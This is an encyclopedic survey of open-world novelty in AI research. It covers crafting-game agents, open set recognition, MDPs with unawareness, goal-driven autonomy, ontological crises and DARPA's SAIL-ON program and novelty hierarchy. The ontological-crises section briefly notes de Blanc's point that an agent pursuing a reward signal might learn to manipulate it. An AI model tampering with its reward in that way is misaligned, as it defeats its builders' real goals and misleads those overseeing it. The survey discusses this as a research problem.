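# Open-World Novelty: Formal Theories and the DARPA SAIL-ON Program

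## Agents, their models and the closed-world assumption

Open-world novelty, in artificial intelligence, is change that breaks the assumptions behind a system's design or training, such as a new kind of object, a rule that no longer holds, or an action that now works differently. Researchers study how a system can notice such a change and carry on with its task. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, define the field by "sudden and unannounced changes" that degrade performance because the designers did not anticipate the conditions or the training data did not cover them. Much of the experimental work comes from SAIL-ON, a program that the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) ran from 2019 to 2023.

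The problem remains after the end of SAIL-ON. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava et al., 2026) describes a language-model agent that works through a computer's command line and saves its output to a certain directory. This strategy fails if the directory becomes read-only, even though the task has not changed. Nobody wrote down the assumption that the agent can write to the directory; the model picked it up as a habit in training. Written assumptions are easier to examine, which is one reason novelty researchers have spent so much time on small crafting games.

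### Agents, plans and operators

An agent takes in observations of its surroundings and chooses actions. In *NovelGym* (Goel, Wei and colleagues, 2024), a software platform for novelty experiments, an agent consists of sensors, actuators, a store of knowledge (which may start out empty) and a function from observations to actions. It moves around a grid that contains trees, ore, a crafting table and a trader, and its goal is to craft a pogo stick. The pogo stick comes from Polycraft World, a modified version of Minecraft. *Polycraft World AI Lab (PAL)* (Goss, Steininger and colleagues, 2023) describes a pogo-stick task from SAIL-ON in which the agent starts in a walled field of 30 by 30 blocks with five trees and one crafting table. It has to chop wood, make planks, sticks and a tree tap, draw rubber from a tree, and combine the parts.

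An agent's observations depend on its sensors. In NovelGym, one kind of observation lists the distance to the nearest object of each type along each of eight beams, spaced 45 degrees apart, along with the inventory. Another kind is a set of symbolic facts, such as "the agent is holding nothing" and "there are five oak logs in the world".

An agent's domain model is built from symbolic facts like these. It describes what exists in the agent's world and what each action does. Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, in their textbook *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (2025), call such models descriptive. A descriptive model specifies an action's preconditions, which must hold before the agent can perform it, and its effects, but not how to carry it out. To plan to fetch a book, you need to know which shelf it is on and whether you have a free hand, but not how much room there is for your fingers.

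A planning operator is the entry for one action. NovelGym's operator for making sticks, put into words from the planning language PDDL, is short:

| craft_stick | |
|---|---|
| Preconditions | The inventory holds at least 2 planks |
| Effects | Planks in the inventory: minus 2. Sticks in the inventory: plus 4 |

A second operator, craft_planks, turns one oak log into four planks. A third, craft_pogo_stick, requires the agent to face the crafting table and have two sticks, a block of titanium, a diamond and a piece of rubber.

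A planner searches for a sequence of operators that leads from the present state to the goal. Let f(s, a) be the state that results when the agent performs action a in state s, with f undefined wherever the preconditions of a do not hold. A plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ is a solution if applying f step by step from the initial state ends in a goal state. For example, an agent that has no planks and needs two sticks can break a tree to get one log, craft the log into four planks, and craft two of the planks into sticks. Before the agent acts, the planner calculates from the model that it will end up with four sticks and two planks.

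The simplest procedure Ghallab and colleagues give for carrying out a plan observes the state and checks whether the next action's preconditions hold. If they do, it performs the action, and if they don't, it reports failure. It never checks the action's effects. If the stick recipe in NovelGym started to yield one stick instead of four, an agent following the thirteen-step version of the task would craft the stick at step six but not discover the problem until step thirteen, when it tried to craft the pogo stick.

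### Reinforcement learning

An agent can also do without operators. In reinforcement learning it tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually adjusts a policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The standard formal setting is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The agent seeks the policy with the highest expected return,

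G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …,

where R₁ is the next reward, R₂ the one after it, and so on. The closer γ is to 1, the more distant rewards count. The NovelGym learner received rewards for subgoals such as breaking a tree or crafting planks, and after 4 million time steps it did about as well as a planning agent. Its knowledge then sits in the weights of a neural network, so there is no line about planks for anyone to correct.

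### The closed-world assumption and the task vocabulary

The phrase "closed world" comes from logic. Reiter's *On Closed World Data Bases* (1977) described a way of answering queries in which failing to prove a simple fact counts as grounds for assuming its negation. *Complete Knowledge Assumption*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's AI textbook, illustrates the idea with household wiring. The user lists only the switches that are up, and the system concludes that all the others are down. This saves typing, but it is safe only if the agent already has every relevant fact.

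The machine learning version of the closed-world assumption, as stated in *AI Autonomy* (Liu, Mazumder and colleagues, 2022), is that every class of object the system encounters in use also appeared in its training. If this is false, a medical-image classifier that encounters a new disease labels it as one of the diseases it was trained on. Both versions assume that everything relevant to the task is already in the agent's model or training data, and this is what the term means in work on novelty.

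Planners usually assume much more. Ghallab and colleagues list "classical planning assumptions" that include a finite set of states and actions, a world that changes only when the agent acts, outcomes the agent can predict with certainty, and full knowledge of the current state. They acknowledge that few if any real environments satisfy all of these assumptions. But such models are much easier to build and use, and their errors may be acceptable if they are rare and do little harm. This defense seems right for a warehouse whose managers keep it orderly, but it is much weaker where the environment can change in ways nobody planned for, because nobody can then predict how frequent or serious the errors will be.

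The term "open world" is less settled. In logic, an open-world reasoner draws no conclusions from missing knowledge. Some researchers use the phrase for classifiers that face unseen classes. *What Do You Mean by "Open World"?* (Xu, 2024) sorts the usages into partially and fully open worlds. The relevant sense for SAIL-ON is the broad one, in which an open world is a setting where things can occur that neither the agent nor its designers provided for.

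An agent's task and model are expressed in a task vocabulary of objects, properties, relations and actions, which helps show what a closed world leaves out. *RAPid-Learn* (Goel, Shukla and colleagues, 2022), which combines planning with reinforcement learning, defines an agent's starting knowledge as four sets: known entities, known predicates (properties and relations), symbolic states, and operators. The NovelGym vocabulary has entities such as oak logs, planks and an iron pickaxe; predicates for holding, facing and being next to something; and counts of items in the inventory and in the world.

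A vocabulary must also be linked to the world. *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) does this with a labelling function, which maps each event in the environment to the propositions that are true of it. Two situations get the same label if they differ only in ways that no proposition describes. Reinforcement learners have a similar limitation because their networks have a fixed layout of inputs and actions. The NovelGym learner's network takes 250 numbers as input and has 28 possible actions as output.

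### Three ways a model stops fitting

Changes to the crafting game can break the agent's model in quite different ways, which affect how the agent can respond.

Sometimes a known quantity has a new value. For example, making sticks might take three planks instead of two. An agent with four planks still gets its sticks and finishes the task, but has one plank left where its model predicted two. If the recipe needs five planks, the same plan fails, because one log makes only four. In both cases, one number in one operator is wrong, and the agent can repair its model by replacing that number.

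A known action can also have a new effect. Suppose that breaking a tree now leaves the log on the ground instead of putting it in the inventory. The agent's model already has separate counts for things in the world and things in the inventory, so the agent can build a correct operator from existing terms. Finding that operator takes more work than adjusting a number, since there are many ways to rewrite an effect and only a few observations to choose between them. A change in when an action works is much the same. In one NovelGym variant, the trader deals only with an agent that stands one cell further away, and the vocabulary happens to include a distance of two. In another variant, however, the "break" action drops logs on the ground only with a certain probability. The agent has a name for every object involved, but an operator with fixed effects cannot represent a probability.

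The hardest case is something for which the agent has no term. In NovelGym's fire variant, the crafting table is burning, and the agent must fetch a bucket of water and put the fire out before it can craft there. The original planning model contains no bucket and no predicate for being on fire, so craft_pogo_stick fails even though all its listed preconditions hold. The agent cannot fix the operator by changing a number, or distinguish a burning table from an ordinary one by rearranging the old predicates. It could accurately record that crafting at this table does not work, but that would not help it craft there. Goel and colleagues tested four agents on this variant, two that used only reinforcement learning and two that combined learning with planning. All four succeeded in every episode before the fire was introduced, then in none until they had trained further.

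Even this test is easier than it looks. For convenience of implementation, the researchers reserved space in the observations for two additional objects, and they left two of the 28 action slots free for whatever a variant required. In the variant where only an axe works on trees, the agent finds the axe in its inventory and "select axe" on its list of actions. The agent is therefore given the new term and has to discover what the axe is good for, which is a real problem but an easier one than arriving at the term unaided.

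The failure a change produces also depends on the agent. For a second Polycraft task, Goss and colleagues trained a network on screenshots of 84 by 84 pixels. Fire would at least appear in these screenshots as a patch of unfamiliar color, but the agent could not have put it out, because it could only move, turn and place an object. The language model with the read-only directory is better off because "read-only" is an ordinary term in its training data. The difficulty there is that a familiar action has a new result.

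### Detection, characterization and accommodation

Holder and colleagues ask an agent in an open world to do three things. Detection is reporting that the world has changed in a way the model does not cover. Characterization is identifying the kind of change. Accommodation (other authors write "adaptation" or "reaction") is changing behavior to perform well again. In the burning workshop, an agent detects the novelty when crafting fails although every precondition holds, characterizes it by inferring that the table has a new property that blocks crafting, and accommodates it by fetching the water.

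Liu and colleagues distinguish detection, characterization and response using the example of a robot that greets hotel guests by name. The robot detects novelty when it sees a face it cannot match. It then characterizes the novelty by deciding what it is looking at. If it sees a person with luggage, it should ask for a name, take some pictures and learn to recognize the guest. A person without luggage is probably not a guest, so the robot need not act. If it sees an animal, it should call an employee. In their account, the robot needs characterization to choose a response, and characterization draws on a lot of prior knowledge about people, dogs and suitcases.

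By contrast, Holder and colleagues report that the agent teams in SAIL-ON developed methods of characterization, but that these did not significantly improve adaptation. They also report that good performance after a change did not directly depend on accurate detection. Some agents used methods that the change did not affect. The two positions may be compatible, because the greeter gets one chance with each visitor, whereas an agent in a game can often keep trying until something works.

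Agents that rely on failure to detect novelty can miss changes that don't make their actions fail. One NovelGym variant adds a chest that holds every ingredient for the pogo stick. The agents that combined planning with learning began to learn only when an action failed. The chest caused no failures, so they kept using their longer method to make the pogo stick.

### Sudden change, gradual drift and retraining

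Many AI systems cope with change without being open-world agents in this sense. Continual learning trains a system on a sequence of tasks while trying to preserve what it learned earlier. Holder and colleagues distinguish it from open-world learning because the change is typically more gradual and stays within the agent's abilities. In *RAPid-Learn*, Goel and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning methods for changing environments also assume continuous evolution. They write that an abrupt change can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites the old, and the agent may have to relearn the whole task. They also criticize pure planning because it needs an accurate and complete model and is often ineffective without one.

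Developers of self-driving cars handle surprises by collecting data from the fleet, retraining the software, and updating every car. This may well be the sensible way to run a fleet, but it doesn't help the first car that encounters the surprise. Holder and colleagues therefore require agents to recognize and adapt to novelty by themselves and in real time, "with limited time and experience".

The definition does not quantify "limited", and the choice of number matters. Holder and colleagues object that reinforcement learning typically needs millions of iterations. The four NovelGym agents needed far fewer to recover from the fire, on average between about 127,000 and 373,000 time steps. That is quick compared with the 4 million steps of the learners' original training, but far too slow for a physical robot. Goel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results, noting that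 robots rarely get the opportunity for so much practice.

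## Theories before 2019 of agents that meet something outside their model

Before SAIL-ON began, researchers in separate fields had formalized parts of this problem. Computer vision had a theory of inputs that belong to no known class, and decision theory had a theory of actions that an agent doesn't know it can take. Planning researchers had built agents that change their goals after a surprise. A short paper from 2011 addressed what happens to a goal when the agent replaces the model that defines it.

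### Open set recognition

An ordinary image classifier computes a score for each class it was trained on and outputs the class with the highest score. It therefore assigns one of those classes to every picture, even a picture of something else. Converting the scores to probabilities doesn't solve this, because the usual method, softmax, makes the probabilities of the trained classes add up to one, which assumes that the list of classes is complete.

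Bendale and Boult (2014), in *Towards Open World Recognition*, discuss a classifier that compares an input x with the mean μₖ of each class k. With d for distance, its probability for class k is

p(k | x) = exp(−½ d(x, μₖ)) / Σⱼ exp(−½ d(x, μⱼ)).

Suppose a single feature separates two classes, frogs with a mean of 0 and dogs with a mean of 10. An input at 10, the most typical dog possible, is 10 closer to the dog mean than to the frog mean, and gets a dog probability of 1/(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.993. An input at 1,000 is 990 from the dog mean and 1,000 from the frog mean. It is also 10 closer to the dog mean, so its dog probability is also 0.993, and no cutoff on this probability can separate the two inputs.

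Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2013) first stated the problem formally in *Toward Open Set Recognition*. They started from the support vector machine, a classifier that divides the space of inputs with a plane and labels everything on one side "dog", however far it is from the training data. In their example, a raccoon falls on the dog side because the training data contained frogs and birds but no raccoons. They call the region far from all known data "open space" and argue that a classifier has no good basis for assigning a label there.

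To measure how much a classifier claims anyway, draw a ball of fixed radius around each training example of a dog, and a much larger ball S that contains all of them. Open space O is the part of S outside the small balls. Let f(x) be 1 where the classifier answers "dog" and 0 elsewhere. The open space risk is

R_O(f) = ∫_O f(x) dx / ∫_S f(x) dx,

which is the fraction of the dog region that lies far from any dog in the training data. Open set recognition then means finding the f that minimizes R_O(f) + λR_E(f), where R_E is the error on the training data and λ sets the balance between the two.

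With one feature, the integrals are lengths. Let the small balls cover the interval from 0 to 10, and let S run from −50 to 50. A classifier that answers "dog" for everything above 0 labels 50 units "dog", 40 of them in open space, so its risk is 0.8. If it answers "dog" only from 0 to 12, 2 of the 12 units are open, and the risk falls to about 0.17. Scheirer and colleagues' method, the 1-vs-set machine, does much the same by adding a second plane on the far side of the dog examples. The exact figure shouldn't be taken too seriously, because it depends on S. If S runs from −500 to 500, the first classifier's risk rises to 0.98. Scheirer and colleagues call the formula "only one theoretical possibility".

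Bendale and Boult also wanted the system to learn the new classes. Their Nearest Non-Outlier algorithm replaces softmax with a score that falls steadily with distance from a class mean and reaches zero at a distance τ. If every class scores zero, the algorithm labels the input "unknown". People then label the unknowns, and the system adds a class by computing the mean of its examples. Bendale and Boult prove that some threshold always reduces the open space risk to zero, but they warn that a classifier with that threshold may barely generalize, since it could reject most new examples of the classes it knows.

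Later papers kept the idea of open space, but some changed its definition. *One-vs-Rest Network-based Deep Probability Model for Open Set Recognition* (2020) argues that a definition based on balls around the data suits only a few shallow models, and redefines open space through the activations inside a deep network. *Cascading Unknown Detection with Known Classification for Open Set Recognition* (2024) treats open space as infinite and bounds it indirectly, by training the network to keep a margin between known classes and sample unknowns.

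All of this works only if unfamiliar things lie far from familiar ones in the classifier's feature space. The survey *Learning and the Unknown* notes that "unknowns need not appear to be uncertain to a learning system". The changed stick recipe in the crafting game is an extreme case, because nothing looks different until the agent crafts a stick. For an agent with a task, the larger gap is that the theory only covers assigning a label, and a person must name each new class. Correctly labeling the burning crafting table "unknown" would be a useful warning, but the theory gives the agent no way to work out that it should use the bucket of water.

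### Actions the agent does not know it has

In a standard Markov decision process, the agent may not know what its actions do, but it has the full list of them. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2014; first circulated in 2010) drops this assumption. Its agent starts aware of only some states and some actions. Unknown states cause little trouble, because an agent that reaches one can try its known actions there and observe the results. Unknown actions are harder to handle, because the agent can't try an action it has never thought of.

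The agent in this theory knows that its list of actions may be incomplete, and it has a special action called "explore". Exploring doesn't change the state of the world, but it may make the agent aware of a new action. It could mean pressing random keys in a video game or thinking about a chess position. The theory models exploration with one function, D(j, t), which is the probability that the t-th attempt reveals a new action if j actions remain undiscovered and the previous t − 1 attempts failed.

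How D changes with t depends on the search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each spot they rule out, so D rises. If the agent tests possibilities at random, D stays constant. For a mathematician looking for a proof, D falls because each failure makes it more likely that no proof exists.

Whether the agent can learn to play near-optimally, meaning that it gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable average reward with a probability as near to 1 as desired, depends on the sum

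D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + …

If the sum of D(1, t) over all attempts is infinite, the agent can learn. If the sum is finite and no single attempt is certain to succeed, no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal play when the missing action could improve on those the agent already has. This is because the probability that the first T attempts all fail is the product of the terms 1 − D(1, t). As T grows, this product shrinks to zero when the sum is infinite, but stays above some positive number when the sum is finite and no attempt is certain to succeed.

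Halpern and colleagues illustrate the second case with D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, the third with 1/16. The probability that the action is still undiscovered after T attempts works out to (T + 2)/(2(T + 1)), which never drops to one half. Two other discovery functions make a useful comparison:

| Chance of success on attempt t | Still undiscovered after 10 attempts | After 100 | After 1,000 |
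|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 1/(t + 1) | 9.1% | 0.99% | 0.1% |
| 1/(t + 1)² | 54.5% | 50.5% | 50.05% |

The first attempt in the second row succeeds half the time, which is better than in the first row, but later progress is much slower. In the third row, 990 more attempts add less than five percentage points.

If the known action gives a reward of 1 per step and the missing one gives 11, then in the third row no policy has an expected average reward above 6, halfway between them. This holds even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and that its reward is 11. In the burning workshop, the agent would not find the action that puts out the fire any more easily from knowing alone that such an action exists and how much the pogo stick is worth.

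Halpern and colleagues give an algorithm, URMAX, that learns whenever learning is possible. It extends an earlier method, RMAX, in which the agent assumes that anything it hasn't tried often enough gives the maximum reward, and therefore tries it. URMAX treats exploring the same way, but needs a rule for when to stop. With N as a bound on the number of states and δ as the acceptable probability of failure, it explores in each state until the sum of the discovery probabilities reaches ln(4N/δ). For one state and δ = 0.05, the target is about 4.38. Reaching it takes 44 attempts if each has a one-in-ten chance of discovery, and 121 if the chance on attempt t is 1/(t + 1). If the chance is 1/(t + 1)², the sum stays below 0.65 and never reaches the target. The agent doesn't need to know the number of states or actions in advance, because URMAX can start with low guesses and keep raising them.

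This result is sharp, but it relies on the agent being given D. A designer can calculate D for a random search through a finite, well-understood set of possibilities, such as the discretized controls of a model helicopter. It is hard to see how anyone would obtain D for the burning table. Whether the sum diverges also depends on how D behaves after arbitrarily many failures, which no finite amount of experience can determine. Halpern and colleagues describe D as the agent's subjective probability, so the reliability of the guarantee depends on how accurate that probability is.

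The theory also doesn't explain how exploring produces an action. *MDPs with Unawareness in Robotics* (2020) describes an agent that becomes aware of a useful action and can then safely perform it, but an agent without the necessary terms can't form the idea of the action. Finally, the theory assumes a fixed underlying process in which the missing actions existed from the start, so it doesn't cover the fire in the workshop, which starts after the agent has learned its job.

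### Goal-driven autonomy

Goal-driven autonomy deals with events that disrupt a plan already under way. Molineaux, Klenk and Aha (2010) introduced the framework and an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) in *Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation*. They tested ARTUE in the TAO Sandbox, a simulator the US Navy uses to train officers in anti-submarine warfare.

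Here the planner outputs both the actions and the states it expects after each of them, so the agent can check an action's effects as well as its preconditions. *Active and Interactive Discovery of Goal Selection Knowledge* (Powell, Molineaux and Aha, 2011) describes a controller that compares each new observation with the expected state and treats any difference as a discrepancy. The controller looks for an explanation of the discrepancy, generates a goal in response to the explanation, and decides which of the pending goals the planner should work on next. Such an agent would notice the changed stick recipe as soon as it used the recipe.

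In one of the Navy scenarios, a ship is carrying cargo when a severe storm hits. The agent's observations no longer match its expectations, and it infers that a storm is the cause. A rule links storms to the goal of sheltering the ship. Each goal has an intensity, a fixed number for its importance. If shelter ranks above delivery, the planner receives the shelter goal and makes a new plan, and delivery stays on the list for later. If another ship starts to sink, rescuing its crew can become a goal in the same way. An agent that could replan but not change its goals would keep looking for better routes to the port.

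ARTUE's weak point is the rule about storms, which an expert wrote beforehand. Powell and colleagues, two of whom helped create ARTUE, say it can't respond to situations for which it lacks hand-coded knowledge about goals. The events that surprise it are ones its designers had thought of. Powell and colleagues' successor to ARTUE, called T-ARTUE, asks an expert which goal to pursue and generalizes from the answers. When a program stood in for the expert and corrected every mistake after each trial, T-ARTUE stayed at 90% of ARTUE's performance after five training trials in a submarine hunt and fifteen in the storm scenario. Without these corrections, it sometimes failed catastrophically because it could not undo a wrong assumption made early on.

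*Learning Unknown Event Models* (Molineaux and Aha, 2014) extends the explanation step to an agent, FoolMeTwice, that may lack a description of the event that surprised it. The agent searches for a history of known events that explains everything it has observed. If it finds none, it may patch the history by assuming that an unknown event changed one fact. The search gives a patch a penalty of 10 and an ordinary revision a penalty of 1, so the agent resorts to unknown events only when known ones fit badly. It then compares the states in which the unknown event may have occurred with those in which it didn't, and uses the comparison to write a new event model.

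Molineaux and Aha's example comes from *The Princess Bride*, whose characters cross a swamp without knowing about its lightning sand. After Buttercup sinks, the agent can construct an event that occurs when she is at a sandy location and not yet sinking, and that causes her to sink rapidly. In simulation, agents that learned such events reached their destinations sooner than versions that did not learn. The agent learns about something missing from its model, but the new event only combines terms it already had, such as "sandy location" and "sinking rapidly". Without a predicate for sand, it could at best list the places where people had sunk.

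Researchers also dispute whether any of this requires separate machinery for goals. Molineaux and colleagues reported that each of ARTUE's components was necessary to its performance. McKenney and Ruml (2023), in *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA*, reply that removing a part from one design can't show that a different design would need it. Their alternative agent has a single aim, to keep costs low, with set costs for moving and for damage to ships. At each turn it generates 30 possible worlds consistent with what it has seen, plans five steps ahead in each, and takes the action with the lowest average cost. They tested it on a 7-by-7 grid where a Navy ship protects four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines. Over 200 random worlds, it did better than fixed patrols and simple reactive rules, and worse only than an agent that could see the submarines. It also began to patrol without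 being programmed to.

McKenney and Ruml make a good case that a capable planner can switch between aims without a goal manager, although their experiment used a simpler world than the Navy simulator and did not run ARTUE itself. The disagreement matters less for open-world novelty because both approaches depend on what their designers supplied. McKenney and Ruml's agent is not told how many submarines there are, but it is given the maximum number and a roughly accurate model of how they behave. Its designers also wrote its costs, just as others wrote ARTUE's rules. The planner would not account for a danger that appears in neither the costs nor the worlds it imagines, and a table of rules would have much the same limitation.

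### Ontological crises

So far, the agent's goal has kept its meaning. Delivering the cargo still means the same thing when a ship seeks shelter. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal loses its meaning when the agent changes its ontology. An ontology here is the agent's model of its environment, including the states and objects it recognizes. A programmer can write a goal as a utility function U, which gives each state in the ontology a number for how desirable it is. If the agent later adopts a better ontology with different states, U has no values for them, and the agent can't rank its plans until they are assigned values. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

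His example is an agent that knows classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, which lets it predict the world better. Atoms are not fundamental in the new model and may not appear in it at all, so the goal no longer specifies which states the agent should bring about.

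One solution is to define the goal over the agent's raw inputs, such as a reward signal, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the people who build an agent usually care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for them. An agent that pursues the signal might learn to manipulate it.

He proposes to translate the goal instead. The translation is a map φ from each state of the new model, O₁, to a probability distribution over the states of the old model, O₀. The utility of a new state is then the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities. The difficulty is choosing φ without a person to say which states correspond.

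De Blanc chooses it by comparing how the models behave. Each has a finite number of states. For every action x, a matrix Tˣ gives the probabilities of moving between states, and a further matrix A gives the probabilities of what the agent's sensors will report in each state. He also introduces a map back from old states to new ones, written φ⁻¹ although it need not be an exact inverse. Good maps should satisfy, as nearly as possible,

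φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ ≈ T₁ˣ, φT₁ˣφ⁻¹ ≈ T₀ˣ, A₀φ ≈ A₁, A₁φ⁻¹ ≈ A₀.

Under the first condition, the agent can translate a state from the new model into the old one, predict the result of an action there, translate that result back, and get about the same answer as the new model gives directly. The second condition is the same test in the other direction, and the last two require the models' descriptions of the sensors to match. De Blanc quantifies the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. A program adjusts the maps step by step to reduce the total mismatch.

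He tried this on a corridor. The agent believes that the corridor has four cells, can step left or right, and can sense only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that there are five cells. The best map from ten runs of the program gives the translation below. The last column applies the same map to a different goal, standing one cell short of the right end:

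| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Value if the goal was old cell 4 | Value if the goal was old cell 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The original goal translates intuitively into standing at the right end of the longer corridor, largely because only one cell in each model produces the right-end sensor reading. For the other goal, the translation gives new cell 4 the highest value, which seems reasonable, but it also gives the middle cell about half the full value. That partial value comes from uncertainty in the map about which old cell the middle one corresponds to, not from the goal itself.

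The two models also match less closely than the table suggests. If the agent steps right from the middle cell, the new model puts it in cell 4 with certainty. Going through the old model and back with de Blanc's printed matrices gives a probability of only about 0.36 for cell 4 and about 0.50 for cell 5. This mismatch does no harm to a goal at the end of the corridor, but it could matter for one that depends on the cells in between.

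De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and computationally intractable for large ontologies. It covers only models that have finitely many states and share the same sensors and actions, and de Blanc's program settled on different maps from different starting points. The method also begins after the agent has acquired the new model, so it can't help an agent that has noticed a failure but has no better model. De Blanc expects the two models to be similar because both are supposed to describe the same world. After a sudden change, however, the old model may have been right about the world before the change, and a close match between the two could hide the difference the agent needs to notice.

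## DARPA's 2019 call and Langley's account of changing environments

The theories above each cover one kind of surprise, such as an unknown class, an unknown action or an outdated ontology. In 2019 DARPA asked researchers for a general theory of novelty and for agents that could cope with it in several domains. DARPA's *Teaching AI Systems to Adapt to Dynamic Environments* (2019) announced the SAIL-ON program that February. In it, the program manager, Ted Senator, used chess as an example. The board might become larger in the middle of a game, rooks might start to move like bishops, or the aim might change from checkmating the king to capturing all the pawns. Senator wanted an AI system to detect, characterize and accommodate novelty, and also to update its model of the world. Updating is a separate step because an agent can stumble on a response that works while its model remains wrong.

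### The definition of novelty

DARPA's call for proposals, *Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON)* (2019), followed on 15 March. It defines novel situations as those that "violate implicit or explicit assumptions about agents, the environment, or their interactions". A later passage places these assumptions in the agent's model of the external world, so a situation can be novel for one agent but not for another. Because implicit assumptions count, the definition also covers cases like the read-only directory.

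A change can meet this definition without doing any harm. Kejriwal and Thomas (2025), in *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games*, describe a Monopoly simulator they developed for SAIL-ON. In Monopoly, a player must own every property of one color before building houses on any of them. Boardwalk and Park Place are both blue. If Boardwalk turns lime green, a color no other property has, the owner of either property can build on it immediately. If both turn lime green, the change breaks an assumption about colors, but the best strategy stays the same. Kejriwal and Thomas call the definition good but very broad.

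### Why DARPA thought earlier methods had failed

DARPA described the limits of each earlier approach in a sentence or so. Expert systems, which apply rules that specialists write down, failed partly because they were brittle and needed expensive updates as the world changed. Case-based reasoning was supposed to adapt old solutions to new problems, but in practice it came to retrieve similar cases without adapting them. Transfer learning, which applies what a system learned on one task to another, takes careful engineering before deployment and doesn't happen while the system is in use. Deep learning is highly sensitive to input changes that people can't perceive.

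The complaints about expert systems and transfer learning are much the same, that people have to do the adapting. The complaint about deep learning seems a weaker argument about novelty. An invisible change to a picture should not change its label, so a network that changes its answer is reacting to something it should ignore. When an agent meets a novelty, it more often makes the opposite mistake and carries on as before even though something important has changed.

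DARPA noted that the Go program AlphaGo Zero and the poker program Libratus generated many of their own training examples, but that their rules, inputs and outputs never changed. Senator argued that the military could not rely on retraining, as developers of self-driving cars do, because collecting data from millions of miles of off-road driving in hostile places would be impractical. DARPA acknowledged that open set classifiers could recognize new classes with reasonable accuracy, but said they do not apply when the environment, task or goals change during execution.

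DARPA also criticized how researchers ran their experiments. They often created the novelties that their own systems then had to handle, and they had no systematic way to measure novelty.

### Three technical areas

DARPA structured the program partly to answer that criticism. It divided the work into three technical areas and gave them to different teams.

Teams in the first area, novelty characterization and generation, each chose a domain in which a capable AI program already existed. They had to maintain a shared classification of novelties and build a novelty generator, which is software that inserts changes into the domain. Teams in the second area, open world capabilities, built the agents. DARPA wanted methods that were not specific to one domain, so it required each team's agents to be tested in several. A government team was responsible for the third area, evaluation and transition,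 and would check the results independently and apply the agents to a military problem. Holder and colleagues report that DARPA selected ten agent teams and six evaluation teams, with a firewall between the two groups.

DARPA told the generator teams that their most important challenge was to keep agents and their designers from easily predicting the novelties. It preferred generators with unpredictable output to ones that pick from a long list of prepared changes. The teams also had to identify each novelty's level in the classification. This requirement makes unpredictability harder to achieve, because a generator that can label everything it produces works within categories its designers already have.

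Agent teams could propose an agent that needed to be told that a change had occurred, or even what level of change to expect, as long as they explained how they would reduce or eliminate this need.

DARPA planned 42 months of work in three phases. The first would last 18 months and cover infrastructure and initial capabilities, and the next two would last 12 months each and bring harder challenges. In the first phase, the government team would compare possible military applications, and DARPA would choose one. The government team would build a novelty generator for it in the second phase and run the final evaluation in the third. DARPA committed only to the first phase; the other two were options that depended on funding and on each team's progress.

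### The prototype hierarchy

DARPA's draft classification had nine levels. Langley lists them in order in *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (2019). *About Novelty*, a web page for a novelty-generator project, defines them and sorts them into three groups. The page repeats the definition of goals under capabilities, apparently by mistake, so the capabilities entry below follows Langley, who equates capabilities with the effects of an agent's actions. The examples apply the levels to the crafting game and are not DARPA's.

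| Level | What changes | Example in the crafting game |
|---|---|---|
| **Entities and attributes** | | |
| 1. Object classes | A new class of object or entity appears | There is a new kind of ore |
| 2. Object attributes | A feature such as color or shape starts to matter | Only trees with dark bark give rubber |
| 3. Representations | Entities and features have a different description, such as new coordinates | The agent's map arrives rotated by 90 degrees |
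| **Interactive** | | |
| 4. Relations | Entities can stand in different static relationships, such as adjacency | Ore occurs only next to water |
| 5. Interactions | Entities affect one another by different rules | A broken tree leaves its log on the ground |
| 6. Capabilities | An agent's actions have different effects | The trader can break blocks |
| **External** | | |
| 7. Environment | A condition affects all entities in a similar way | The ground is slippery everywhere |
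| 8. Goals | Actions serve different objectives, especially those of an opponent | The trader starts to compete for diamonds |
| 9. Context | The same actions have a different meaning | The trees belong to somebody, so chopping them is theft |

DARPA presented the hierarchy as a "starting point" and invited corrections. It acknowledged that the levels might be in the wrong order, that some might be missing or redundant, and that the list left out other dimensions, such as how often novelties occur and whether they are local or global. Proposers could submit their own version if they gave examples of every level in at least one domain besides their own. The generator teams had to deliver a revised hierarchy every six months. DARPA eventually wanted an accepted theory of novelty, with measures of how difficult each novelty is for an AI system. After several revisions, the program ended with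 eight types.

Even the lowest levels were hard to apply consistently. Kejriwal and Thomas call a biased die in Monopoly a class novelty, though they are not sure that it belongs to an unseen class. In *An Integrated Architecture for Online Adaptation to Novelty in Open Worlds*, Loyall, Pfeffer and colleagues tested an agent in the same simulator and counted changes in die-roll probabilities as attribute novelties. Kejriwal and Thomas think the distinction is unimportant in practice, but it would matter to anyone using the levels to measure difficulty.

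Changes on the same level can also differ a good deal in how hard they are to detect. Loyall and colleagues put both a new purchase price for Boardwalk and a loaded die on level 2. Their agent can detect the new price as soon as it sees it, but to detect the loaded die, it has to gather statistics until the rolls become too unlikely for a fair die.

### Langley's problem statement

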